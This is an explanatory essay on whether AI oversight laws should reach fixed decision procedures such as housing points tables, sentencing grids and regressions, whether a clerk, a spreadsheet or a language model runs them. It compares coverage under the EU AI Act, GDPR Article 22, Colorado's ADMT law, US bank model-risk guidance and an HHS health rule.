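# Should AI oversight cover decision procedures whether or not a machine runs them?

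## What a formal decision procedure is and how one is overseen

Governments, employers and lenders make many decisions about people by fixed written methods. A points table ranks families for public housing. A sentencing grid gives a judge a range of months, and a risk score shows a parole board how often similar prisoners reoffended. Some of these methods are older than the electronic computer. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) now attach duties such as testing, notice and appeal to some of them, but usually only where a computer runs the method. Often the duties apply only where the computer "infers" something instead of following steps that a person wrote.

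A city might allocate subsidised apartments by points. In one branch office, a clerk reads each application, fills in the points table by hand and adds up the total. In a second, the clerk types the facts into a spreadsheet that contains the same table and calculates the total. In a third, a trained model reads the application and returns the points. (A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from data. Coglianese, in *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, says the distinctive ability of such programs is finding complex patterns in large datasets.) A family with the same facts should get the same score in all three branches, and if the table is unfair, it is unfair in all three, but an AI law may cover only the third.

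A law with a machine-based scope applies to the table only when a computer, or a certain kind of computer system, runs it. A procedure-based scope would cover all three branches, whatever the executor, meaning whoever or whatever applies the procedure to a case. A consequence-based scope covers every decision of a certain importance, so it would also include a fourth branch where an official reads the files and picks a family without using the table.

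### What makes a procedure formal

A formal decision procedure is a fixed method that turns specified facts about a case into a result, a score or a range, so that two people who apply it to the same facts should get the same answer. The psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996) defined formal prediction methods in much the same way in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. They contrasted methods whose results are exactly reproducible with conclusions that a person reaches "in the head". Their formal methods include regression formulas, actuarial tables, plain sums and computer programs, so a method can be formal whether or not a computer runs it. Applying a fixed cutoff to a single variable also counts, so an income limit would qualify.

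They wrote about prediction, but many formal procedures don't predict anything. The housing table, for example, ranks need. An actuarial tool is a narrower kind of formal procedure, with items and weights that come from statistics on past cases.

The city could allocate apartments without a formal procedure. It could adopt a vague standard, such as "Apartments go to the families in greatest need." Two conscientious officials can apply that aim to the same file and disagree without either having made a mistake. Or the city could leave the choice to an official's free judgment. Glaser, a sociologist writing for parole board members, described their task as collecting a large variety of information about an offender, then somehow combining all the pros and cons into one evaluation.

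A checklist can look like a formal procedure without being one. Suppose a form lists health, children, arrears and time on the waiting list as factors for a housing official to consider. The list helps the official remember each factor but doesn't specify how much it counts. The checklist would become a formal procedure if it included the rule "offer an apartment if three or more boxes are ticked".

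A procedure can be formal even if its inputs are guesswork, because "formal" describes the step from inputs to result. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 scale for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy. Some of its 30 items were close to plain fact, such as how long the psychosis had lasted. Others were deep interpretations of character, including whether the patient was "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic". The rule for adding up the items was still fixed.

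Coglianese and Lai (2022) use a much wider notion in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*. They treat all human decision-making as algorithmic, from the brain's neural networks to legislative, judicial and administrative processes, and ask whether the human or the digital algorithms would work better. This notion is fair for setting up a comparison, but it would be close to useless as the scope of a law because it would cover everything a government does.

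### One applicant, scored

Here is an invented version of the city's table.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Household has no home of its own | 4 |
| Each child under 16, up to three | 1 |
| Doctor certifies that present housing worsens an illness | 2 |
| Each full year on the waiting list, up to three | 1 |
| Eviction for unpaid rent in the past five years | −3 |

A household with 8 points or more gets the next vacant apartment, one with 5 to 7 stays on the list, and one with fewer than 5 gets a refusal.

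An applicant has slept on her sister's sofa since March with her two children, aged 9 and 14. She has been on the list for two years and four months and has no doctor's letter. Three years ago she left an apartment after the landlord gave her written notice over unpaid rent; the matter never got to court. She gets 4 points for having no home, 2 for the children and 2 for the wait. Her total is 8, so she gets an apartment.

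But someone had to find the facts. If a home visit turns up a lease for the sister's spare room, the applicant loses the first 4 points and is refused. Someone also had to interpret the items. The total above assumes that leaving after a landlord's notice isn't an "eviction". A clerk who thinks it is will write down 5, and the family will have to wait. An executor may also be able to override the procedure, which means departing from the result it gives. If the younger child fell seriously ill last week and the certificate is still in the post, an official with this power can offer the apartment anyway, or can pass over this family for another one.

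Changing who or what runs a procedure can also change who or what makes these judgments. With the spreadsheet, the clerk who types "no" in the eviction cell still makes them. If a model reads the applications instead, its reading determines what counts as an eviction for every applicant in the city, perhaps without anyone noticing that this required a judgment.

### Six instruments

Six instruments cover most of the range over which the scope of oversight is in dispute.

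1. A hand-scored points table: the housing table, with a clerk and a pencil.
2. The same table in a spreadsheet.
3. A sentencing grid. This is a chart with the seriousness of the offence along one side and the defendant's criminal record along the other. The cell where the two meet holds a range of months. The US federal courts have the best-known one.
4. A three-factor fraud profile. Officials at a benefits agency decide that claimants who moved house in the past six months, work for themselves and live alone deserve a closer look, and software flags everyone who matches. The officials picked the factors themselves, from experience or on a hunch.
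5. A logistic regression. A computer goes through past cases and finds the weight for each item that makes the formula agree best with what actually happened. For a new case, one adds up the weighted items and a fixed S-shaped curve turns the sum *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), so that a sum of −1 gives 27% and a sum of 1 gives 73%.
6. A language model applying a written manual. The model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, receives the manual and the case file and writes out a result.

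How a procedure was made is separate from what runs it, and the examples in the list combine the two in different ways. The fraud profile needs software to get through a million claims, though no part of it came from data. The regression needed a computer for the fitting, but a parole officer can then apply it with a pocket calculator. In the language model example, the manual is the formal procedure and the model only executes it, unreliably if it scores the same file differently on two runs. If someone instead asks the model, without the manual, which family ought to have the apartment, the result is free judgment by a machine, which a machine-based scope would cover but a procedure-based scope would not.

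### From Burgess's parole table to trained models

Today's risk scores descend from a parole table that came out of a corruption scandal in Illinois. In *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, Stevenson and Cox (2026) recount that inmates murdered a deputy warden during an escape in 1926, and that police then found letters showing he and other officials had been selling parole for cash and political favours. The governor appointed a commission, and one of its members, the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, studied the records of 3,000 parolees from three prisons. In 1928 he published a table based on 21 factors, each worth one point.

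Schuessler's *Parole Prediction* (1955) describes a table that gave a man one point for each category he fell into whose members had violated parole less often than average. On that account the table was a crude actuarial tool, but Grove and Meehl say that expert opinion decided which factors were favourable. Of the 68 men with 16 points or more, 1.5% had violated parole, compared with 43.9% of the 287 men with 7 to 9 points and 76% of the 25 men with 2 to 4 points. Three prison psychiatrists also judged parolees' prospects. Grove and Meehl report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the table at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and that they were undecided about a sizeable share of the men.

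Illinois adopted the method in 1933, and people carried it out. Laune, in *A Technique for Developing Criteria of Parolability*, describes how the state employed sociologists to apply it to every male prisoner who came before the parole board. Not all of the factors they scored were factual. Stevenson and Cox list race or nationality among them, along with a prisoner's "social type", for which the options included hobo, gangster and ne'er-do-well. They trace the enterprise to the eugenic idea of the born criminal, but allow that such origins do not automatically condemn the tools now in use. No other state used a parole prediction instrument until the 1960s. Statistical crime prediction spread widely from the 1980s and 1990s on, and judges in many states now consult scores at bail, sentencing and parole, produced by more sophisticated methods within the same framework. Machine learning has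 since extended data-driven scoring to hiring and lending, and Coglianese notes that in some cases the program makes the decision on its own.

### The tools of oversight

Most of the tools people now propose for overseeing AI were used earlier in personnel testing. Several appear in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) adopted for tests and other ways of choosing staff.

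Validation means checking on real cases that a procedure predicts or measures what it is meant to. Under the guidelines, an employer can do this in three ways. A criterion-related study compares scores with performance on the job. A content study shows that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. A construct study shows that the test measures a trait, such as patience, that matters for doing the job well. Evidence that is good enough to justify using a test with a pass mark may be too weak to justify ranking everybody by score.

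Checks of this kind found weaknesses in the early parole tables. Schuessler describes a table built from data on 5,683 federal prisoners released in the year to June 1934. Violation rates moved steadily with the score in that group, but erratically among the 2,838 men released over the next six months. Another check compared each of 22 published tables with predicting the most common outcome for everyone, and found that the tables reduced errors by an average of 16 percent. Burgess's table also had a construct problem. Parole was supposed to depend on whether a prisoner had reformed, but Stevenson and Cox found only one item in the table, the punishment record in prison, that could have reflected reform.

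Disclosure means that the city publishes its table, or at least tells applicants that it uses one. Giving reasons means explaining one person's result, so the applicant who got 5 learns that she lost three points because of the landlord's notice. She can use this explanation to appeal, which means asking someone with the power to change the result to review it. She might dispute the facts or the city's interpretation of "eviction". An ordinary appeal is poorly suited to a complaint that the table should never deduct three points for an eviction, because a win would change the score of everyone else on the list with an eviction.

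In an audit, someone other than the executor examines many cases at once. An auditor can give the same fifty files to two clerks, or run them through the language model twice, and count how often the scores differ. Audits need records, and the guidelines call for scoring under standardised conditions and for records, open to inspection, of how each procedure affects applicants by race, sex and ethnic group. If an employer keeps no such records and a group is underrepresented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

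Periodic review exists because procedures, even those made by hand, become less accurate as conditions change. Illinois built a new parole table by hand in 1938. Schuessler reports that when researchers compared it with the record of 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, violations at each score were consistently below the table's figures, by about 13 percent on average. A larger study by Lloyd Ohlin, covering 8,013 parolees, confirmed that the table was out of date, and Ohlin devised a way to correct it every year using the latest first-year violations. He also found that 12 items worked as well as the original 21, and the Illinois State Prison switched to 12.

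The last tool is a test for adverse impact, a markedly lower success rate for one group under a rule that is neutral on its face. The usual test is the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In an example from Raghavan and Kim (2024), 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants receive a benefit. The ratio is 74%, so the procedure fails. It would have passed if 72% of Black applicants had been selected. The test uses only the two selection rates, so the result is the same whether a person or a machine did the selecting.

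The four-fifths rule is a rough measure. When pass rates are high, it can miss large differences in failure rates. Pass rates of 99% and 80% give a ratio of 81%, which satisfies the rule, although the second group fails twenty times as often as the first. When there are few applicants, a single hire can change the result. If an employer hires nine of ten men and seven of ten women, the ratio is 78%, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 89%. The guidelines allow for both problems. A gap that satisfies the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers. An employer can generally keep a procedure that fails the rule if it has validated the procedure, but it should use an equally valid one with less adverse impact where one is available.

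The EEOC may rescind the guidelines. The National Law Review lists this among ten actions the agency plans for the coming year, and notes that the plan does not change existing law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal is already at the White House for review.

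## Which procedures current laws cover

A housing applicant can demand notice, reasons or an appeal under a law only if the law's definitions cover the method that scored her. Legislators and regulators in the European Union and the United States have written those definitions quite differently. The EU's AI Act clearly covers a language model that scores applicants, but US bank regulators deliberately left such models out of their guidance. The guidance does cover logistic regression, a much simpler method that, on one reading, falls outside the AI Act.

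### The EU AI Act

The act attaches its duties to an "AI system", which Article 3(1) defines in one long sentence. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split that sentence into seven elements:

1. The system is machine-based.
2. Its designers meant it to operate with some level of autonomy.
3. It may adapt after deployment.
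4. It has objectives, explicit or implicit.
5. It infers from its input how to generate outputs.
6. The outputs are things like predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
7. The outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment.

The first element excludes the hand-scored housing table and a sentencing grid that a judge reads off the page. Villalobos-Quesada points out in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* that most of the other elements exclude very little. The definition says a system "may" adapt, so adaptation isn't required, and it accepts both explicit and implicit objectives, which covers every objective. The autonomy element also excludes little, because the Commission finds enough autonomy in a system that needs typed inputs but then generates an output by itself, which arguably describes the clerk's spreadsheet.

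So the scope depends mainly on inference. In recital 12, part of the act's preamble, the legislators wrote that the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". They wrote that inference goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". The techniques they listed as making inference possible are machine learning, which works from data, and logic- and knowledge-based methods, which work from knowledge that people have encoded.

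The European Commission excludes ordinary spreadsheets from the definition, along with database software that filters records by fixed criteria, such as a search for all customers who bought a certain product in the past month. The housing spreadsheet is therefore excluded, and so is the three-factor fraud profile, which is the same kind of filter even if the officials chose its factors badly.

Longer sets of human-written rules are harder to classify. The Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, though people defined their rules too. Programmers encoded what specialists knew, and the program reasoned from a patient's symptoms to a conclusion. Presumably the act covers a benefits agency's program that draws conclusions by chaining 400 eligibility rules together, but not one that only checks whether three conditions are all met. The Commission offers no test for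 the cases in between, and its examples don't help much. It lists search methods among the covered techniques but excludes a chess program that uses minimax, a classic search method, partly because the program doesn't learn from data.

The law covers the language model that uses the manual. The city's staff wrote the manual, but the model learned from data how to read it, and the Commission gives language models as an example of machine learning.

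### The dispute over logistic regression

Logistic regression is a common way to build a credit score or a reoffending score, so it matters a great deal whether the act covers it. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, would have covered it, because it listed statistical approaches among the covered techniques. Legislators later replaced this definition by method with the present wording, which describes what a system does. *What are AI systems?* (Meinel, Baum and colleagues, 2026) traces this change and attributes it partly to the influence of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation with its own definition of AI.

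In paragraph 42 of the guidelines, the European Commission excludes systems that improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". A vendor could read this as an exemption for regression itself. Villalobos-Quesada thinks the Commission more likely meant tools that make a regression faster to compute. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, took a similar view in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It relied on paragraph 45, where the Commission distinguishes software that tunes its own computing performance from software that adjusts a decision-making model. A regression that helps decide who gets a public benefit is a decision-making model, so the ICCL puts it within the act.

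In paragraph 49 the Commission excludes any system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Its examples are mostly averages, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's mean. A regression with ten weighted items does more than take an average, but the Commission sets no threshold for what counts as basic. Taken literally, the wording would even exempt a large neural network that predicts no better than a simple rule.

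The ICCL also objects to the Commission's reasoning. Recital 12 joins learning, reasoning and modelling with "or", so any one of them should be enough to go beyond basic data processing. Yet the Commission classes the methods it excludes as basic while conceding that they can infer. It also suggests that long-established use is a sign of basic data processing, which the ICCL calls bizarre. This objection is a good one, because if age counted in a method's favour, the scores most like Burgess's parole table of 1928 would be the best candidates for exemption.

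The text gives a stronger case for including regression than for excluding it. A computer derives the weights from past cases, so natural persons did not "solely" define the rules. The Commission's guidelines also describe basic data processing as involving no learning or modelling at any stage of a system's life, including its construction. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer. Villalobos-Quesada applied the definition to SPIDeRR, a regression that estimates the probability of rheumatic disease from an online questionnaire. Researchers chose the variables, a computer fitted the coefficients, and the finished formula does not change in use. Her analysis depended on autonomy and inference, and she found no clear criteria for either.

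Meinel and colleagues worry that companies may exploit this uncertainty. They argue that technically simple software can still produce high-risk outcomes, and their main example is COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They see room for regulatory arbitrage where a rule-based system contains the results of statistical or machine learning methods. Suppose a company fits a regression, rounds the weights to whole points, has a manager adopt the points as policy and puts them into ordinary software. An inspector who looked only at the software would see a points table. Meinel and colleagues would emphasize "limited controllability" instead of technical complexity as the sign of an AI system. That might catch some disguised models, but it would presumably leave out the housing table, since the city controls every number in it.

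### When the high-risk duties start

The act imposes no duties on most systems that meet the definition. Its heavier requirements apply to uses it lists as high-risk. The National Law Review notes that Annex III, the list for stand-alone systems, includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The annex also includes eligibility for essential public benefits and services.

Those requirements do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them in an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The act's definition of an AI system and its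 outright prohibitions have applied since February 2025. A city that uses a language model to rank families today is therefore using an AI system, but the high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027.

### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has an older rule on automation that includes no inference test. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person reach a human, give their view and contest the decision.

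Any computer processing of personal data is "automated", however simple. A spreadsheet that sent out refusals by itself would fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, although the AI Act doesn't cover it. Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply if a clerk looks at the spreadsheet's total and then genuinely decides.

The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked SCHUFA for the data behind it, the agency gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the items and weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when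 deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the law would have a gap, because the duty to explain would fall only on the bank, which would not have the information.

Since SCHUFA, whether Article 22 applies depends on how heavily people rely on the score. A regression or a language model used in lending is covered if its result almost entirely determines the decision, even when a bank employee signs the letter. It is less clear whether the housing spreadsheet is covered, because SCHUFA concerned one company's score and another company's decision, while the city's clerk calculates the total and acts on it in the same office. The fraud profile is also uncertain, because closer review of a claim may not affect the claimant significantly enough, though automatically stopping payments surely would.

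If the clerk adds up the points with a pencil, Article 22 doesn't apply, even if she follows the table without exception. The family can still have a wrong fact corrected, because the GDPR's general rules extend to paper records in an organised filing system. Criminal sentencing falls outside the GDPR and under a separate EU directive.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing Article 22. The change is part of a package of digital reforms that, as White & Case explain, also includes the AI Omnibus. It would turn the right in Article 22 into a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. It would also let a company use the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision. The article would still cover only solely automated decisions.

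### Colorado's computation test

Colorado's 2024 AI law defined AI by inference, much as the EU's does. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces it with rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), for decisions made from 1 January 2027. ADMT is technology that processes personal data and "uses computation to generate output", such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The definition applies whether the rules came from data or from a person. This settles the argument over logistic regression, which is covered when software runs it.

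A test as wide as "computation" would cover nearly every office computer, so the legislators excluded calculators and databases. They also excluded spreadsheets that "require human analysis" and don't use machine learning, foundation models or large language models. A loan officer could therefore work out a regression on a pocket calculator without using ADMT, while a colleague who ran the same formula in a loan program would be using it. Whether the housing spreadsheet is excluded depends on what "human analysis" means. The clerk must decide whether the landlord's notice was an eviction, which sounds like analysis. But once she enters the facts, the spreadsheet produces the total and she only has to read it.

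The act also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. This exclusion may be hard to apply to language models. If a model summarises a file as "evicted three years ago", it has in effect taken three points off the family's score, and a lawyer could argue that it has classified the applicant.

The ADMT must also "materially influence" a consequential decision, meaning that its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The decision has to concern education, employment, residential property, finance, insurance, health care, or essential government services and public benefits. Sentencing isn't on the list. The law excludes fraud prevention, so it probably doesn't cover the fraud profile, although ending someone's benefit because of a match looks like a decision about eligibility.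 It is also unclear whether the law covers any of the public-sector examples, because it lists government services as a covered field but places the duties on "a person doing business in Colorado", which doesn't clearly describe a housing department.

People whom the act protects get notice that an organisation is using ADMT. If the outcome is adverse, the organisation must give them a plain-language account of the ADMT's role within 30 days. They can ask for corrections to their data and for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to change the decision, must consider the primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. This kind of review could also help a family whose clerk misread the eviction item on a paper form, but the act doesn't give it to them. The act also doesn't require anyone to validate a scoring method. Only the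 state attorney general can enforce the act, and legislators provided $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post for the first budget year.

### What bank regulators call a model

US bank regulators have overseen scoring methods for longer, under the heading of model risk, which is the loss a bank may suffer from relying on a faulty or misused model. Their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, defined a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that applied "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be expert judgments, provided the output was a number.

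In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaces that definition with a narrower one. A model must now be "complex", and the definition no longer mentions mathematical theories or "techniques, and assumptions". The regulators also exclude simple arithmetic, such as sums in spreadsheets, and deterministic rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind their design or use.

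Neither definition mentions a computer, so a regression is still a model if an analyst calculates it by hand. This brings the guidance closer to a procedure-based scope than the AI Act or Colorado's law. Coverage depends on where the method came from. If a bank's managers drew up a lending table from experience, SR 11-7 might have covered it, but SR 26-2 almost certainly does not. If the bank's statisticians derived the points in an identical table from past loans, the design rests on statistical theory, and there is a good case that the table is a model. It might still be too simple to qualify, although the regulators apply their principles to "traditional statistical and quantitative models".

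In a footnote, the regulators exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) from the guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore doesn't cover a language model that applies a lending manual, and the regulators expect a bank's ordinary risk management to determine the controls for it. That may be adequate at a careful bank, but it is odd that the guidance gives detailed advice on validating the most predictable statistical tools and excludes the least predictable.

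The practical difference may be small, because SR 26-2 is advice. A bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, though examiners can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The Federal Reserve expects SR 26-2 to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

### A health rule that includes paper flowcharts

A 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) covers any "patient care decision support tool". HHS issued it under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. *§ 92.4 Definitions*, in the online federal code (eCFR), defines such a tool as "any automated or non-automated tool, mechanism, method, technology, or combination thereof" that an organisation uses to support clinical decisions. Like the US guidelines on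 employee selection, the rule applies whether or not a machine runs the procedure.

The HHS rule on patient care decision tools covers a points table whether a triage nurse fills it in by hand or in a spreadsheet. HHS's proposal had described tools ranging from flowcharts and clinical guidelines to complex computer algorithms, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. The definition extends beyond formal decision procedures, since some clinical guidelines are only checklists. But its subject matter is narrow. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* (2024) explains that the rule excludes tools for billing, administration and scheduling, so it would also exclude a hospital's profile for spotting billing fraud.

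Section 92.210 imposes modest duties. A hospital or insurer must make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. HHS does not prescribe particular measures or require a hospital to obtain a developer's training data. Whether a hospital has done enough depends partly on its size and resources, and on whether it used the tool as the developer intended. This flexibility makes it easier to include paper tools, because a small clinic can review its flowchart without commissioning a technical audit, but it also makes it hard to tell what a clinic must do to comply.

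Organisations had until 1 May 2025 to meet these duties, and § 92.210 is still law. A federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but only so far as they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS does not list § 92.210 among the affected provisions in its Federal Register notice (2026), and the department confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

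How far HHS will enforce these duties is less certain. In July 2026 HHS (2026) announced that it was removing disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. Disparate-impact liability is liability for unequal effects without a discriminatory purpose. The change took effect immediately, according to LeadingAge's *HHS eliminates disparate impact provisions from Title VI regulations*. The change did not repeal § 92.210. But Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital could now argue that a triage table with unequal effects is lawful unless somebody intended those effects. HHS now seems less likely to contest that argument.

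### The six instruments under each law

The table below assumes that each instrument is used in a field the law covers, except where the law excludes an instrument because of its field. In the bank and health columns, the housing table and the sentencing grid stand for a lender's or hospital's equivalents. The grid is on paper, and the regression runs in software.

| Instrument | EU AI Act | GDPR Article 22 | Colorado SB 26-189 | Bank guidance SR 26-2 | Health rule, § 92.210 |
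|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-scored points table | Out | Out | Out | Out | In |
| Same table in a spreadsheet | Out | Unclear; in if it issues results by itself | Unclear; depends on "human analysis" | Out | In |
| Sentencing grid | Out | Out | Out | Out | In, for a clinical equivalent |
| Three-factor fraud profile | Out | Unclear; in if a match stops payment automatically | Probably out | Out | Out, for billing fraud |
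| Logistic regression | Disputed; probably in | In if the decision-maker relies on it heavily | In | In | In |
| Language model applying a manual | In | In if the decision-maker relies on it heavily | In | Out | In |

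## The arguments for and against covering procedures that people run

Of these laws, only the US health rule clearly covers a points table that someone fills in by hand. Whether the others should cover it too depends on where the harm comes from. The case for a procedure-based scope has four premises:

1. The harms come from the rule itself, from the facts that people feed into it and from what they do with the result.
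2. The same harms occur when people run the rule.
3. Under a machine-based scope, an organisation can keep the rule and avoid oversight by moving it to paper or by having an employee sign off on each result.
4. Oversight of all formal procedures, including those on paper, is workable.

If all four are true, duties such as validation and notice should attach to the procedure, whoever or whatever runs it.

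The idea behind the argument is older than AI laws. The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses wrote in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003) that killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a new high-technology device. She and four colleagues applied similar reasoning to the draft EU AI Act in UNSW Allens Hub's *Submission on Positioning Australia as a Leader in Digital Economy Regulation* (2022). The draft banned AI systems that harm people by distorting their behaviour with subliminal techniques, and the five saw no good reason to limit the ban to AI. They found it easy to justify requiring risk assessments for high-risk activities, but not requiring them only when the activity involves AI. They attribute the EU's choice to the Commission's original task, which was to draft a regulation of "AI".

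Most legislators have made the same choice. In a June commentary, the University of Florida (2026) reports that 1,500 AI-related laws have been introduced in US states this year, and criticizes most of them for focusing on tools instead of the systems and people that use them.

### Harms from the rule and harms from the machine

The housing table deducts three points for an eviction. A family evicted over a landlord's false claim of arrears loses those points whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a language model does the sum, so the deduction does the same harm in each case. Bad inputs also have the same effect in all three cases, as does misuse, such as treating a low place in the queue as proof that a family doesn't need help.

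But some harms do seem to come from the machine, and opacity is the usual example. A neural network can have millions of weights, and nobody can tell from looking at them why it made a particular decision.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, doubt that opacity distinguishes machines from people. A loan officer who explains a refusal gives a reason, such as an unsteady income, but she can't describe the process in her brain that led to it. Much of that process consists of impressions and hunches, and people often invent a reason afterwards without realising it. Others accept such reasons anyway, because that is how people justify their actions to each other. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour, through beliefs and desires instead of mechanisms, the "intentional stance". Zerilli and his colleagues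 would ask an algorithm's owner for something comparable: which factors counted, and what would have changed the result. Demanding the inner workings as well would hold the algorithm to a standard that no human decision-maker meets.

Psychologists have made a similar case. The Psychologist reports on a team who think people delude themselves about how well they understand human decisions, and who warn that holding more accurate algorithms to stricter transparency standards could harm society. The magazine broadly agrees but notes that the argument depends heavily on the words "more accurate".

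The philosophers Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that a double standard is often justified. They use the example of the Lion Air crash of a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the plane's stability software, which pushed the nose down. An engineer who wants to prevent the next crash needs to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing doesn't help. Because people can redesign software far more easily than they can rewire a brain, Günther and Kasirzadeh hold people more responsible for what software does and would normally expect them to explain its design, unless that is too burdensome. They add that some neural networks use features that don't correspond to anything a person could state as a belief, so those networks can be explained only through their design.

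Both sides compare an algorithm with a human mind, and a hand-scored table is neither. People chose its design, which is written down, and they can easily change it. So Günther and Kasirzadeh's reason for demanding more from algorithms applies to the table too, even when a clerk runs it. The clerk's judgment about whether a landlord's notice was an eviction stays hidden, but for that judgment the ordinary reasons that Zerilli and colleagues have in mind seem good enough. Opacity justifies extra duties for complex models, but it is a poor reason to exempt a table from duties that the people using it could easily meet.

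Seeing a procedure's design doesn't settle whether a decision was right. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that understanding why a decision is correct helps people who want to contest it more than transparency does. With full disclosure, the housing applicant would learn that applicants lose three points for an eviction, but not why the number is three, or why a family with an eviction should wait longer at all. The city owes her that answer in all three branches. A contributor to the law blog Verfassungsblog makes a similar argument for keeping the existing human standard of explanation for official decisions, so that the agency stays fully responsible however it reached the result.

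Machines can also change after approval. A vendor can retrain a model, or replace the language model behind a service, without the city noticing, whereas a paper table stays the same until somebody rewrites it. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, criticises most proposed safeguards as static assessments. The possibility of unnoticed changes is a good reason to keep a record of each version and retest after every change. But a rule can also become inaccurate by staying the same. Illinois's 1938 parole table overstated the risk for men released only a year or two later. Clerks change too, and a new one may read "eviction" differently from their predecessor.

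### When people run the rule

People can run a bad rule without a machine. State employees in Illinois, for example, scored prisoners by hand on race and "social type". Opponents of covering procedures that people run can accept this and still argue that a machine makes the same rule much worse, because it applies the rule to more people and does so faster.

Kaminski (2023), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, explains how a law can stop working even though its wording stays the same. Lawmakers write a rule with a certain setting in mind, and new uses of technology can change that setting enough to upset the balance they struck. An appeals office with three staff may be enough when clerks issue 50 refusals a week. If software issues 5,000 a week, applicants still have a right to appeal but may wait years for a hearing.

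The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is mostly hurting his own business, and the people he rejects can apply elsewhere. It is different if he promised to use other criteria or is rejecting people because of their race. The moral problem starts when many employers use the same screening tool, because the same people then lose out almost everywhere.

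Suppose ten landlords each wrongly reject one good tenant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good tenant is one in ten billion. If they all rely on the same score, with the same error rate, the chance is one in ten. About 1,000 out of 10,000 good tenants would then be unable to rent from any of them, even though each landlord is as accurate as before.

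Creel and Hellman blame uniformity for this, and uniformity doesn't require a computer. Ten landlords using the same paper points table would shut out the same 1,000 people. Even ten different models can make the same mistakes if their makers trained them on similar data. Creel and Hellman propose keeping several models of similar quality and picking one at random for each case, which would also work with several paper tables. Their argument therefore supports a threshold based on how many decisions depend on a procedure. Software would cross it more often than paper, but a national sentencing grid applied on paper would cross it too.

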